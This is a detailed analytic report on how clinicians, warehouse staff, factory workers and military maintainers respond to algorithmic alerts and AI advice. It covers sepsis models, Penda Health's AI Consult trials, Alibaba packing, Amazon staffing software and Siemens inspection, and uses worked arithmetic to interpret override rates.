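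Mirugwe states that staff at one major health system acknowledged only 13% of the Epic Sepsis Model's alerts in 2023. This is not a safe benchmark for how staff respond to those alerts, because the study Mirugwe cites for it did not evaluate the sepsis model. *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* (Edelson, Churpek and colleagues, 2024) compared six scores for general deterioration, meaning death on a ward or transfer to intensive care. One of them was Epic's Deterioration Index, a separate product.

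### The arithmetic of false alarms

The second version's results at Michigan show why staff can have good reason to disregard an alert even when the model behind it is fairly accurate. Of the patients in the analysis, 4.1% developed sepsis. The model's sensitivity, the share of septic patients it flagged, was 60%. Its specificity, the share of other patients it left unflagged, was 83%. In 10,000 hospital visits, that gives:

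| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 246 | 1,630 | 1,876 |
| No alert | 164 | 7,960 | 8,124 |
| **Total** | 410 | 9,590 | 10,000 |

The positive predictive value is 246 ÷ 1,876, or 13%, which matches what Wong and colleagues measured. There are about 23 patients without sepsis for each patient with it, so false alerts for 17% of the patients without sepsis far outnumber correct alerts for 60% of those with it. If only 1% of patients developed sepsis, the same model would have a positive predictive value of 3.4%. At Michigan's prevalence, raising specificity to 96%, which the model achieved at one of the other sites, would raise the positive predictive value to 39%.

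An alert raises the estimated probability that a patient has sepsis from 4.1% to 13%. A nurse who answered "no sepsis" to every alert without looking at the patient would be right 87% of the time, but the other 13% of patients would have sepsis, which can kill. Whether a check is worthwhile also depends on how long it takes. If each check takes five minutes, the nurse spends about 38 minutes for every septic patient the alerts identify. If staff have already recognized sepsis in about half of those patients, the time doubles to 76 minutes for each patient they would not otherwise have noticed.

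Repeated alerts make this worse. The model recalculates its score every 15 minutes, and Wong and colleagues found that staff at Michigan would have to handle 35 alerts for each one followed by sepsis within 12 hours. If each alert took five minutes, that would be nearly three hours of work. Software can suppress repeats for several hours after the first alert, which reduces the total but doesn't make any single alert more likely to be right. A nurse with other sick patients may reasonably decide to attend to them instead, but a nurse who dismissed every alert would also dismiss the 246 correct ones.

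### Alert volume and fatigue

Physicians who disregard alerts in this way are responding to how useful the alerts are. Alert fatigue is different, because it also lowers attention to the useful ones. The two are hard to distinguish in a log, and the evidence that the number of alerts drives overrides is weaker than the term "alert fatigue" suggests. Van der Sijs saw no clear relationship between the share of orders that set off an alert and how often physicians overrode the alerts. Physicians overrode 90% of alerts in one of her studies, where the software interrupted 36% of orders, and 94% in another, where it interrupted only 14%. She cautioned that there were too few studies to rule out a link. The five-year rise in Boston is consistent with fatigue, but also with physicians gradually learning that the alerts were seldom useful.

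Too many alerts can still overwhelm a hospital. According to *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, the University of Michigan switched off its Epic sepsis alerts in April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, because nurses reported getting too many alerts. The pandemic had changed the mix of patients, which can make a model less accurate. With wards so full, staff would have found it difficult to act on even correct alerts.

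Hospital staff complain that sepsis alerts appear too often and don't help. *Evaluation of sepsis CDS tool knowledge and utilization among graduate medical trainees* (Hijjawi and Ssentongo, 2026) reports a 2022 survey of trainee physicians at a Pennsylvania hospital about a rule-based sepsis alert. Of the 80 who knew the alert, 62.5% reported alert fatigue and 77.5% found it unhelpful. Among the 67 who were dissatisfied with the alert or its accompanying treatment guide, 75% complained that the alert flagged patients who did not have sepsis, 69% that it flagged patients already on treatment, and 67% that it appeared too often. Only 13.7% of the trainees responded, and those with complaints were perhaps more likely to respond.

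### TREWS and COMPOSER

Clinicians paid far more attention to alerts from TREWS, a sepsis system from Johns Hopkins University. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* (Henry, Kornfield and colleagues, 2022) reports results from two years at five hospitals. The system generated 31,591 alerts, and clinicians entered an evaluation for 89% of them, 53% within an hour and 73% within three hours. They confirmed sepsis in 38% of the alerts they evaluated, or about 10,700 alerts, a third of the total. A hospital that counted all the others as overrides would report an override rate of 66%, even though clinicians evaluated 89% of the alerts.

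It probably helped that TREWS, at the first hospital, waited for a sign of organ dysfunction before alerting. Clinicians had told the developers early on that they wanted to be able to verify an alert. Waiting gives up some warning time, but the clinician who opens the chart has something to check. None of the 20 physicians and nurses interviewed there fully understood the model, and few seemed to mind. They relied on what they saw at the bedside, on colleagues' recommendations and on their own experience of when the system was right. The 38% is still not an independent measure of accuracy, because the clinicians who confirmed the alerts had already seen them.

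COMPOSER withholds alerts on unfamiliar cases. Boussina and colleagues cite earlier work in which this cut false alarms by 75%. Withholding alerts may also block some correct warnings about unusual patients, who then depend on staff to notice the illness. In use, the software produced about 235 alerts a month across two emergency departments, or about eight a day, compared with 20 a day in Houston.

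After COMPOSER went live, 9.5% of sepsis patients died, compared with a projected 11.4% without it. The difference of 1.9 percentage points corresponds to 22 lives over five months, with a 95% interval of 0.3 to 3.5 points. The death rate in the two years before was 10.3%, so the observed fall was 0.8 points. The other 1.1 points come from a statistical projection that deaths would have risen without the software. That projection may be right, since it adjusts for season and for how ill the patients were, but more than half of the estimated benefit depends on it. The researchers did not examine whether more patients without sepsis received unnecessary antibiotics.

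### Why quick answers do not prove that answering helped

The evidence that TREWS saves lives has a different weakness, because it comes from a study that did not randomise patients. Boussina and colleagues describe this 2022 study at the five hospitals, in which patients had lower mortality, less organ failure and shorter stays when a clinician confirmed the alert. Mirugwe calls it a trial that showed reduced mortality, but it compared flagged patients whose alerts clinicians confirmed promptly with those whose alerts they did not confirm promptly.

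Patients whose alerts were answered quickly may have differed from the others from the start. Suppose a system flags 1,000 patients with sepsis. Of these, 600 have typical signs and a 10% death rate, and 400 have confusing signs and a 20% death rate. Assume that answering faster does not affect survival. Clinicians recognise typical sepsis easily, so they answer 80% of those alerts quickly, but only 30% of the confusing ones.

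| | Typical signs | Confusing signs | Deaths | Death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick answer | 480 | 120 | 48 + 24 = 72 | 12% |
| Slow or no answer | 120 | 280 | 12 + 56 = 68 | 17% |

Patients whose alerts were answered quickly do better by five percentage points, even though answering had no effect. Adjusting for age and severity helps only if the record includes what made the case confusing. Staffing can produce the same pattern, because both the answer and the treatment come late on an overloaded night shift. The pattern can also appear if a physician starts antibiotics before answering the alert. The bias could also go in the opposite direction if clinicians respond fastest to the patients who look closest to death, in which case the comparison could hide a real benefit.

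With COMPOSER, antibiotics came about 20 hours sooner when the nurse chose to notify the physician than when the nurse closed the alert without answering. They also came about 13 hours sooner when the nurse answered "no infection suspected", although that estimate narrowly missed statistical significance. Telling the system that a patient has no infection is unlikely to speed up antibiotics. The unanswered alerts probably involved different patients or busier shifts, which may also explain part of the 20-hour difference.

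Randomly choosing which patients' alerts staff will see avoids this problem, provided the analysis includes every flagged patient, whether or not staff answered the alert. Boussina and colleagues cite two small randomised studies of sepsis warnings. In one, with 142 patients, fewer died in hospital when staff used a machine-learning algorithm. The other tested Epic's model at a single centre, and patients in the alert group spent more days alive and out of hospital over the following four weeks. Epic's model therefore has a favourable randomised result despite performing poorly in validation studies, while the main evidence for TREWS and COMPOSER is still observational.

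## What to expect in clinics: AI advice on diagnosis and treatment

A sepsis alert covers one illness and a prescribing alert one drug order, but a large language model can comment on almost anything a clinician writes down, from a missing temperature reading to an unnecessary antibiotic. The best documented example of a model used this way, only to advise, is AI Consult. Penda Health, a social enterprise with 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, introduced it in 2024. Penda's patients mostly see clinical officers, who study for three years, complete a one-year internship, and then diagnose and prescribe on their own. AI Consult sends clinicians' notes, without patients' names, to OpenAI's GPT-4o and displays the model's comments.

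Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a visit in which AI advice helped find a heart defect. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer, thought a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose had a cold. The advice, shown in a yellow box on her screen, was to check his heart because his heart rate was high. She heard an abnormal sound through her stethoscope, and a specialist confirmed the defect. Njeri finds the advice helpful about half the time and says that even when it isn't, it is seldom wrong.

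### Advice on request

In the first version, clinicians had to click a button in the patient's electronic record to get feedback. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports that they did so in about 60% of visits. Use took months to approach that level. *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* (Obong’o, Njenga and colleagues, 2026) reports, based on the system's logs, that use rose from 4% to 47% of visits over eight months in 2024 and averaged 21.7%.

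Some clinicians told the interviewers that they asked for advice only in complex or unclear cases. Clinicians who do this get no help when they are confident but wrong. Those visits also don't count towards the override rate, because the system never displayed a recommendation.

Clinicians rated the tool's advice in 31% of the visits where they used it, and 99.5% of those ratings were positive. Their notes suggest that the advice had much less influence than the ratings imply. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, had physicians review 1,469 uses of the tool from July to September 2024. Clinicians changed nothing in response to the advice in 62% of cases, made minor changes in 24% and made major changes in 13%. When they changed something, it was the treatment plan in 79% of cases and the list of possible diagnoses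 in 33%. One clinician, for example, corrected a two-year-old's dose of an allergy drug.

Many of the unchanged notes needed no change. But the reviewers had safety concerns about the clinician's original notes in 547 cases, and the advice led the clinician to remove or reduce the risk in only 118 of them (22%). The reviewers also judged 115 of the model's responses (7.8%) potentially harmful, and 67 of those (58%) ended up wholly or partly in the final notes. Clinicians seem to have been more than twice as likely to accept harmful advice as helpful advice.

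Part of that contrast probably comes from how the reviewers counted. The researchers re-examined the most serious cases and found that most involved omissions, such as the AI endorsing a wrong treatment that the clinician had already written down. A clinician who changes nothing after such an endorsement appears to have adopted harmful advice, while one who changes nothing after helpful advice appears to have rejected it. Knowing the baseline agreement would help separate these effects, but the review had no comparison group. An endorsement can still do harm if it stops a clinician from reconsidering.

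Penda's own staff had earlier audited 100 randomly chosen cases and found no harmful advice. Even if the auditors missed nothing, the true rate of harmful advice could be as high as about 4%, given the sample size. The result also depends on who reviews the cases. In the later review, one evaluator accounted for 10 of the 37 cases classed as major safety concerns.

### Advice in the background

In January 2025, Penda replaced the button with a version that checks every visit. Whenever a clinician finishes a field in the record, such as the patient's main complaint, the diagnosis or the medication, the software sends the notes so far to the model. The response has one of three colours:

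- Green is a tick that indicates no concerns.
- Yellow is a bell that the clinician may open or leave alone.
- Red is a pop-up about a potentially serious problem, which the clinician must acknowledge before continuing.

After acknowledging a red alert, the clinician can change the decision or keep it. After a change, the software checks the notes again and may return yellow or green. Penda had first considered running the check only when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to change it.

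Penda's main measure was the share of visits "left in red", meaning the last check in at least one category was still red. This measure doesn't separate alerts that clinicians overrode from those they ignored or never saw.

### The 2025 rollout

From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave the new version to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. For the other half, the software ran silently. Korom and colleagues report 39,849 visits in total, but the two groups in their table add up to 39,579. OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) lists 20,859 visits in the AI group, while the table lists 20,589, so someone probably swapped two digits.

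At first, 35% to 40% of visits in both groups ended with an unresolved red alert, so displaying the alerts had made very little difference. Without the silent group, Penda's managers would have seen only that more than 60% of visits ended with no red alert, and might have concluded that clinicians were using the tool well.

Some early failures were technical. The software slowed under load, and red alerts did not always appear. Penda cut the average response time to under three seconds and adjusted the alert thresholds. In March it began coaching clinicians. Experienced colleagues at each clinic explained the tool and gave weekly feedback, and managers showed clinicians their own rate of unresolved alerts and how they ranked among their peers. Coaches also asked clinicians to write their notes during the visit, because some had been writing them after the patient had gone to collect medicine.

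| | First month | After coaching began |
|---|---|---|
| Visits left in red, alerts shown | 35%–40% | fell to 20% |
| Visits left in red, alerts hidden | 35%–40% | about 40% |
| Relative fall in treatment errors (95% interval) | 4.3% (−3.0% to 11.1%) | 12.7% (6.8% to 18.3%) |
| Relative fall in diagnostic errors (95% interval) | 6.4% (−5.6% to 17.1%) | 16.0% (6.9% to 24.2%) |

The error figures compare clinicians who saw the alerts with those who did not. The reductions in errors in the first month are not statistically significant, and the confidence intervals for the two periods overlap. Coaching may well have increased the benefit, but the technical repairs came around the same time, and the study can't separate their effects.

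Korom and colleagues based these figures on 5,666 visits, which physicians rated without knowing which clinicians had the tool. The reductions are relative, and the underlying error rates were high. Treatment errors fell by 12.7%, or one fewer for every 13.9 visits, which implies that the raters found them in about 57% of visits without the tool and just under 50% with it. Two physicians rating the same visit agreed only modestly better than chance on whether the treatment was wrong. When GPT-4.1 did the rating, the measured reduction in treatment errors was 21.5%. A clinic that uses one language model to grade the effects of another may therefore overestimate the benefit.

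Clinicians who saw the alerts also began to trigger fewer of them. The share of their visits in which the first check in at least one category came back red fell from 45% to 35%, while it stayed at 45% to 50% in the silent group. By the end, the groups differed by 10 to 15 percentage points in visits that started red and by 20 points in visits that ended red, so perhaps half or more of the improvement came from clinicians not triggering the alert at all. A log of responses to alerts would not show this. Korom and colleagues interpret it as learning. Clinicians may have learned medicine, but they may also have learned to write fuller notes, since a missing vital sign is enough to trigger a red alert.

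The averages also hide a group of clinicians whom coaching helped only briefly. Among clinicians with the highest rates of unresolved alerts (the 90th percentile), the rate worsened again towards the end, and Korom and colleagues suspect that these clinicians were generally disengaged. Among those with the lowest rates (the 10th percentile), it fell from 20% to zero. A rate of zero isn't necessarily ideal, because the raters found no treatment error in about a third of the visits where the last treatment check was red. A green check doesn't prove that care was good either, since the raters found treatment errors in 34% of the visits where that check was green. A manager would have to read some of each clinician's cases to know what an unusually high or low rate means.

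Following the advice made visits longer, from a median of 13.0 minutes without the tool to 16.4 minutes with it. Only about 40% of patients responded when Penda telephoned them eight days later. In the AI group, 3.8% said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Two patients died in cases that staff reported as safety concerns. One was a young adult with chest pain, whose clinician was in the silent group. The software logged several red alerts calling for closer examination of the heart and lungs, but nobody at the clinic could see them. The other was an infant with low oxygen levels, for whom the software recommended oxygen. This was early in the rollout, when alerts did not always appear, and it is unclear whether the clinician saw the recommendation. Reviewers considered both deaths potentially preventable.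 An organisation that runs a system silently should decide beforehand whether someone will check its most urgent outputs, even though intervening would weaken the comparison.

OpenAI paid for the study, advised on the tool's further development, took part in the analysis and reporting, and selected the physicians who rated the visits. Blinding the raters offers some protection against bias, but OpenAI had a commercial interest in the result and was involved at nearly every stage.

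### The 2026 trial

A second study was more independent of OpenAI and tested whether patients recovered. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, enrolled 9,691 patients at Penda's 16 clinics between April and July 2025. In this cluster-randomised trial, they randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult, and each officer's patients formed one cluster. The Gates Foundation funded the trial. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical guidance but had no role in the trial's design or analysis.

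The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days. This included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned emergency or higher-level care, and safety events such as a missed diagnosis or death. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the AI group and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the other group. After adjustment for clinic and clinical officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI (odds ratio 0.77, 95% interval 0.55 to 1.08), but the difference was not statistically significant.

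The raw percentages slightly favour working without the tool, while the adjusted result favours working with it. The likeliest reason is that the two groups saw their patients at different clinics. Zimmerman, the busiest clinic, contributed 1,088 patients to the AI group and 401 to the other, whereas Pipeline contributed 90 and 585. If treatment fails more often at the clinics that supplied most of the AI group, that group will look worse even if the tool helps everywhere. An invented example with two clinics shows how:

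| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic X | 72 of 3,000 (2.4%) | 30 of 1,000 (3.0%) |
| Clinic Y | 12 of 1,000 (1.2%) | 45 of 3,000 (1.5%) |
| **Both clinics** | 84 of 4,000 (2.1%) | 75 of 4,000 (1.9%) |

AI cuts treatment failures by a fifth at each clinic. The failure rate for the clinics combined is still higher with AI, because three-quarters of the AI patients attended the clinic where treatment fails more often. The adjusted analysis avoids this distortion by comparing officers within the same clinic. It also allows for differences between officers, so one officer with many patients and many failures has less influence on the result.

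This explanation is an inference, because the published results don't include failure rates for each clinic. The estimated effect favoured AI at 14 of the 16 clinics, which fits this explanation, but the statistical model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average, so the agreement is weaker support than it seems. Michigan Public reported a 23% decrease in treatment failures and noted that it was not statistically significant. The percentage is misleading without the raw figures, which show more failures in the AI group.

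Agweyu and colleagues had planned the trial to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2% to 1%. They estimated that the tool led to five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to one more. A large benefit is therefore unlikely, but the trial can't rule out a small one. Bilal Mateen, one of the trial's investigators, told Michigan Public that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 patients. The trial may also understate how much the tool would help clinicians who have never used it. All 16 clinics had used the on-request version in 2024, so many officers in the comparison group had probably already learned from its advice.

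The clearest improvement was in the notes. An expert panel reviewed 2,000 visits, and the odds of a more favourable rating were about 1.7 times as high with AI for both the diagnosis and the treatment plan. But there was no significant difference in how often clinicians used antibiotics correctly or diagnosed and treated high blood pressure. Better notes don't always mean better care, especially since the software let clinicians copy its suggestions into the record. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) relied less on notes by using on-site physicians and laboratory tests to evaluate a language model's advice at two Nigerian clinics.

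### What clinicians did with 1,000 red alerts

The Kenyan trial's panel of six family physicians also reviewed 1,000 red alerts. They rated the advice definitely safe and appropriate in 494 cases, mostly so in 424 (together 91.8%), and somewhat or clearly unsafe or inappropriate in 42. Clinical officers fully followed the advice in 19.5% of cases, partly followed it in 57.3% and did not follow it in 23.2%. The panel judged 71.6% of the officers' responses unjustified.

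That last figure might suggest that clinicians rejected sound advice seven times out of ten. The flow diagram that Agweyu and colleagues published, which traces the alerts from advice to response to verdict, gives a different picture:

| Response to the advice | Justified | Unjustified | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully followed | 180 | 15 | 195 |
| Partly followed | 86 | 487 | 573 |
| Not followed | 18 | 214 | 232 |
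| **Total** | 284 | 716 | 1,000 |

Of the 716 cases in which clinicians failed without justification to follow the software's advice in full, they had done part of what it recommended in 487 (68%) and had rejected or ignored the advice altogether in 214 (30%). Partial responses are common because one alert can contain several suggestions. In an example OpenAI published, the notes for a patient with tonsillitis included a blood test showing anaemia, which the clinician had left out of the diagnosis. The software recommended adding the anaemia, looking for its cause and considering iron tests. The final notes list iron-deficiency anaemia but no iron tests. OpenAI presents the case as a success, but a strict reviewer could count it as an unjustified failure to follow the advice in full. A clinic that records each suggestion separately can see whether staff are leaving out trivial steps or essential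 ones.

Clinicians may also have had good reasons that the panel did not know about. In the 2025 survey, one complained of getting red alerts for prescribing injections even after recording that the patient was vomiting everything. Others asked for advice that considered which drugs were available locally. The 71.6% is best read as the share of responses that six experts would not have chosen, some of which may have been right.

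The panel rated 42 of the 1,000 pieces of advice unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians fully followed 9 of these, partly followed 16 and did not follow 17. They rejected or ignored 40% of the bad advice, compared with 22% of the rest, but fully followed nearly the same share of each (21% and 19%). Forty-two cases are too few for precise rates, but they suggest that clinicians provided some, though far from complete, protection against the model's errors.

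These counts can't show how much difference the alerts made because there is no baseline. Penda switched AI Consult off for the trial's comparison group instead of running it silently.

GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models would probably give better advice. That alone might not change the results much, because the panel already judged more than nine in ten red alerts to be sound, and clinicians fully acted on only about a fifth of them.

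### Newborn care and breast screening

Advice on treating sick newborns leaves less room for error. *Human-supervised, large language model-based clinical decision support aligned to national newborn protocols* describes AIFYA, a language-model tool that staff used for 550 newborns at four facilities in rural Kenya. Experts rated 75% of its recommendations correct and 15% partly correct, leaving about 10% that were neither. Of the staff who used it, 92% agreed that it was useful, but like the positive ratings for AI Consult, that figure doesn't show what staff did when the advice was wrong. A newborn unit considering such a tool should ask how many incorrect recommendations staff caught before acting on them.

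In imaging, a clinician can compare the AI's advice with the picture. *Clinical AI Has Boomed* (Handler, 2026) cites a 2025 German study in which radiologists who could choose to consult an AI system found more breast cancers without raising more false alarms. It also mentions studies in which clinicians followed wrong AI advice even though they could have detected the error, so having the evidence available doesn't guarantee that clinicians will use it.

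A higher detection rate doesn't show how often radiologists followed the system. Suppose the system marks 1,000 scans as suspicious, and 10 of them contain a cancer the radiologist would otherwise have missed. If the radiologist dismisses 900 of the marks and follows up the other 100, including those 10, the override rate is 90%, but the radiologist still finds all 10 cancers.

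## What to expect in factories, warehouses and depots

Packers in one of Alibaba's warehouses in China receive computed instructions for each package on which items to put in which box, and in what order. *Predicting Human Discretion to Adjust Algorithmic Prescription* (Van Mieghem, Sun and colleagues, 2022) found that packers departed from these instructions for only 5.8% of packages. Physicians override many kinds of prescribing alert nine times out of ten, but a good part of the difference comes from how the two rates are counted.

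### Packing at Alibaba

Alibaba's original software was designed to leave as little empty space in each box as possible. When packers departed from its instructions, they usually took a larger box. This used more cardboard, and switching boxes partway through took extra time.

The researchers distinguished two reasons why packers deviate from the software's instructions. In an "information deviation", the packer has a better solution because they know something the software doesn't. In a "complexity deviation", the packer can't or won't carry out the instruction exactly as given. The order may contain many items or awkwardly shaped ones, for instance, as Miller (2020) explains in *New algorithm predicts and adjusts to human decision-making*. The log shows a larger box in both cases. A manager needs to know the reason, because a packer with better information can help to correct the software,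 while one who can't work out how to fit the items in needs an easier instruction.

The researchers changed the software's instructions rather than pressing Alibaba's packers to follow them. They used machine learning to predict which packages packers would move to a larger box, and the software then prescribed a larger box for those packages from the start. The trial ran from 27 August to 9 September 2018 and involved 757 workers and 782,360 packages. The researchers randomly assigned orders, not workers, to the old or the new algorithm, so differences between fast and slow packers are unlikely to explain the result.

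For the targeted packages, the rate of switching to a larger box fell from 29.5% to 23.8%, and average packing time fell by 4.5%, according to the published abstract of *Predicting Human Discretion to Adjust Algorithmic Prescription*. A summary on Northwestern University's website gives the switching rates as 30.1% and 24.5%, nearly the same drop.

The override rate fell because the new algorithm's instructions were closer to what packers were going to do anyway, not because packers trusted it more. This saved Alibaba time, but a site that reports a falling override rate should say whether the staff's behavior or the advice changed. The new algorithm probably also prescribed some boxes that were larger than necessary, since packers using the old one did not switch to a larger box for about 70% of the targeted packages. Miller reports that the savings from fewer delays outweighed the cost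 of the extra material, and that the algorithm could save Alibaba more than $2.6 million a year.

Packers switched boxes about five times as often for the targeted packages as they deviated overall. An average deviation rate of 5.8% can thus include a group of cases in which staff reject nearly a third of the instructions, and these are the cases worth studying. The trial also didn't measure how often packers would agree with the algorithm unaided, because it compared two algorithms and had no group choosing boxes without one. That baseline may well be high, since an experienced packer would presumably pick the right box for a single book without being told.

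### Amazon's staffing software

Warehouse managers have more freedom to disagree with software than packers do, and they appear to use it. Business Insider reported in July 2026, based on internal Amazon documents and Slack messages, that managers were overriding or evading software that recommends where employees should work. IT之家's *亚马逊仓库自动化遇阻* (2026), a detailed Chinese account of the article, describes three systems: DOPLERS calculates how many people each area needs, Full Facility Load Balancing recommends moving people between areas, and a third system records when support staff check in at their stations.

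The load-balancing tool rechecks staffing about every three minutes, according to Shopifreaks' *Amazon is testing software that automatically reshuffles warehouse workers in real time* (2026). The documents projected that the tool could save nearly 7 million labour hours and $193 million a year. Amazon disputes both figures and says they came from hypothetical models.

Some managers ignored the recommendations, and some asked engineers to switch off the automatic controls. Amazon's documents also acknowledged that some sites kept more people than the plan allowed, edited time records to hide hours, or exploited loopholes in the rules. A log of accepted and rejected recommendations would not show most of this, because a manager can accept a recommendation on the screen and then edit the time records to keep the extra people.

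The managers gave reasons that would count as private information if they were true:

- The software recommended cutting staff after a brief dip in package volume, although the work was about to pick up again.
- It moved people away from areas that urgently needed them.
- It left people idle while the different systems synchronised.
- It caused packages to circulate through the building repeatedly when they should have been processed the first time.
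- It treated workers as interchangeable. One manager asked whether it understood that a tall, heavily built man was much better at chasing packages than a small woman of 67.

Some of these are complaints about missing data, which Amazon could perhaps supply. Others describe faults in the software, and it wouldn't be sensible to follow a recommendation that sends packages round in circles, however much a manager trusted the software. Managers may also have a reason not to follow the software that has little to do with its accuracy. Shopifreaks' *Amazon warehouse managers don’t like an algorithm dictating their jobs* (2026) points out that Amazon was asking managers to let software decide while still holding them accountable for the results. Keeping a few spare workers protects the manager if something goes wrong, even if it's expensive for the company.

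Amazon's planners wrote that good recommendations were necessary but not enough, and that manual changes and old habits would undermine even the best model. One document stated that "hard enforcement is the end goal for 2026", and the plans would limit how far managers could depart from the software's recommendations. During an early test, one warehouse manager asked for enforcement to be switched off at once and promised to explain later. A product manager disabled it within minutes.

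The planners also argued that nobody can measure an algorithm's accuracy properly unless people carry out its decisions, and El HuffPost's *Apágalo ahora y te lo explico* reports this argument too. They have a point, since nobody sees how an overridden staffing plan would have worked. But the plans also listed fewer manual changes as a measure of success, and once the software blocks such changes, their number will fall whether the recommendations are good or bad. Enforcement also means the tool is no longer advisory, whatever the company calls it.

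Amazon told Business Insider that the article's premise was wrong. It said it was testing the technology at a small number of US sites, that managers still made the final staffing decisions, and that the software only gave them better information. It also said the quotations came from an early planning document and a Slack channel where a handful of managers gave feedback on the pilot, and did not reflect how the system works now.

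The messages come from a channel set up to collect problems, so they can't show how common the resistance was, and none of the accounts gives an override rate. The documents do show that some planners considered overrides serious enough to design controls against them, which is hard to reconcile with a tool that only informs. The story is useful mainly for its list of reasons and workarounds, which another warehouse could check for in its own pilot.

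### Circuit boards at Siemens

The Siemens experiment is much better evidence on whether workers can tell good advice from bad, because the researchers knew the right answer for every item. In June and July 2021, Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues asked employees at a Siemens factory in Zug, Switzerland, to inspect photographs of 200 circuit boards, 28 of which had defects such as missing or wrong components (*Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, 2024). The workers had 35 minutes, or about ten seconds per board, and could compare each photograph with a picture of a faultless board.

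Every worker saw a quality score from 0 to 100 for each board. They knew that a score below 90 suggested a defect and that the AI could make mistakes. The researchers randomly assigned each worker to see either the score alone or the score with a heatmap, a coloured overlay marking the places where the AI had detected something unusual. Both groups saw the same scores.

Workers with only the score followed 93.5% of the AI's correct judgements and overruled 86.4% of the wrong ones. Those with the heatmap followed 98.6% and overruled 96.9%. Both groups did well compared with the clinic studies, where staff at Penda Health fully rejected or ignored only 40% of the unsafe advice in red alerts.

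The percentages hide how differently the two groups compared with the AI working alone. The AI caught 92.9% of the defective boards, or 26 of 28, and its overall accuracy figures imply that it also flagged 3 of the 172 good ones. It was wrong about 5 boards in 200. Applying the workers' rates to those numbers gives the following averages per worker:

| | Score only | Score and heatmap | AI alone |
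|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements overruled | 12.7 | 2.7 | 0 |
| Wrong judgements followed | 0.7 | 0.2 | 5 |
| **Errors in 200 boards** | 13.4 | 2.9 | 5 |
| Override rate | 8.5% | 3.8% | 0% |
| Share of overrides that caught an error | 25% | 64% | – |

Workers with only the score caught more than four of the AI's five mistakes, but they introduced nearly 13 of their own by overruling it when it was right. The factory would have had fewer errors if they had accepted every score. They also detected only 82% of the faulty boards, compared with the AI's 92.9%. Workers with the heatmap detected 93% and rejected very few good boards, and 73.1% of them outperformed the AI alone. Both groups took about five seconds per board.

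Workers caught the AI's mistakes often enough with both displays, but with the score-only display they also overrode too much correct advice. A plant manager can easily overlook this problem by checking only how often workers catch mistakes, since catching mistakes is the reason for having a person there.

The heatmap probably helped by showing workers where to look, so they could see for themselves whether a component was missing. It raised factory workers' balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on good boards and on faulty ones) by 7.7 percentage points. When the researchers repeated the task with online workers who had no experience of the job, the heatmap raised balanced accuracy by 6.3 points, so most of the benefit evidently doesn't depend on expert knowledge.

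Whether a heatmap helps people judge the AI's advice seems to depend on how visible the fault is. Senoner and colleagues ran a parallel experiment in 2024 in which 113 American radiologists looked for lung lesions on 50 chest X-rays. With the heatmap, radiologists followed 82.1% of the AI's correct judgements, compared with 72.4% without it, but they overruled only 50.8% of the wrong ones, down from 57.7%. The heatmap made radiologists more inclined to agree with the AI whether it was right or wrong, whereas it made factory workers better at telling correct judgements from wrong ones. A plant whose defects are faint or hidden inside the product may get a result closer to the radiologists'.

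Several features of the experiment make it a poor guide to the exact rates a factory should expect:

- The figures for wrong advice depend on only five boards. If one of those defects had been harder to see, the rates could have been quite different.
- The share of defective boards, 14%, was higher than workers normally encounter. A worker who finds a defect in every seventh board has good reason to stay alert.
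- Each worker took part for at most 35 minutes, which is too short for the slow decline in checking that follows months of correct advice.
- No group worked without the AI, so the experiment can't show whether the score alone was better than nothing.
- Of the 56 employees who took part, the researchers excluded six who ran out of time and two who approved every board. The advantage of the heatmap held when they were included, but a factory can't exclude such people from its production line.

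### Predicted failures

A worker on an inspection line can see the fault and decides within seconds. A maintenance planner may have to take an aircraft out of service because software predicts that a part will fail, even though nothing looks broken and the aircraft may be needed the next day.

The US armed forces have had trouble turning such forecasts into repairs. They spend nearly $90 billion a year on maintaining weapon systems, according to The Cipher Brief's *Is AI the right fit for predictive military maintenance?*. The Pentagon issued its first memo on predictive maintenance about two decades before the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed progress in December 2022. The auditors interviewed maintenance officials and visited units. Defense News (2022) reported that the services had begun pilots on some weapon systems but did not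 regularly replace parts in response to forecasts. It attributed this to weak oversight, a lack of concrete objectives and little support among maintainers.

GAO's *Military Readiness* made 16 recommendations to the Army, Navy, Air Force and Marine Corps, including that they make plans to implement predictive maintenance. The audit doesn't give an override rate. If a service has no plan for who should act on a forecast, many forecasts may never reach anyone who could accept or reject them. Counting these as overrides would blame maintainers for the service's lack of a plan.

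Two military examples suggest what might help. An evaluation on the USS Mason, a Navy ship, examined how the crew responded to maintenance prompts, which most programmes did not record. Airforce Technology also reports that the Air Force chose aircraft such as the B-1 bomber and KC-135 tanker partly because those responsible for maintaining them had argued for the new approach. Starting with volunteers makes sense, but their results will probably look better than those of other units.

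Since the audit, the Air Force has made PANDA its official system for condition-based maintenance. The tool covers 16 aircraft fleets and routinely generates more than 30,000 recommendations and alerts, according to ExecutiveGov's *Air Force’s AI-Powered Toolkit Designated as System of Record for Condition-Based Maintenance*. C3 AI (2023), which developed PANDA with the Air Force, advertises 92% accuracy for "alerts scored" and hundreds of failures detected.

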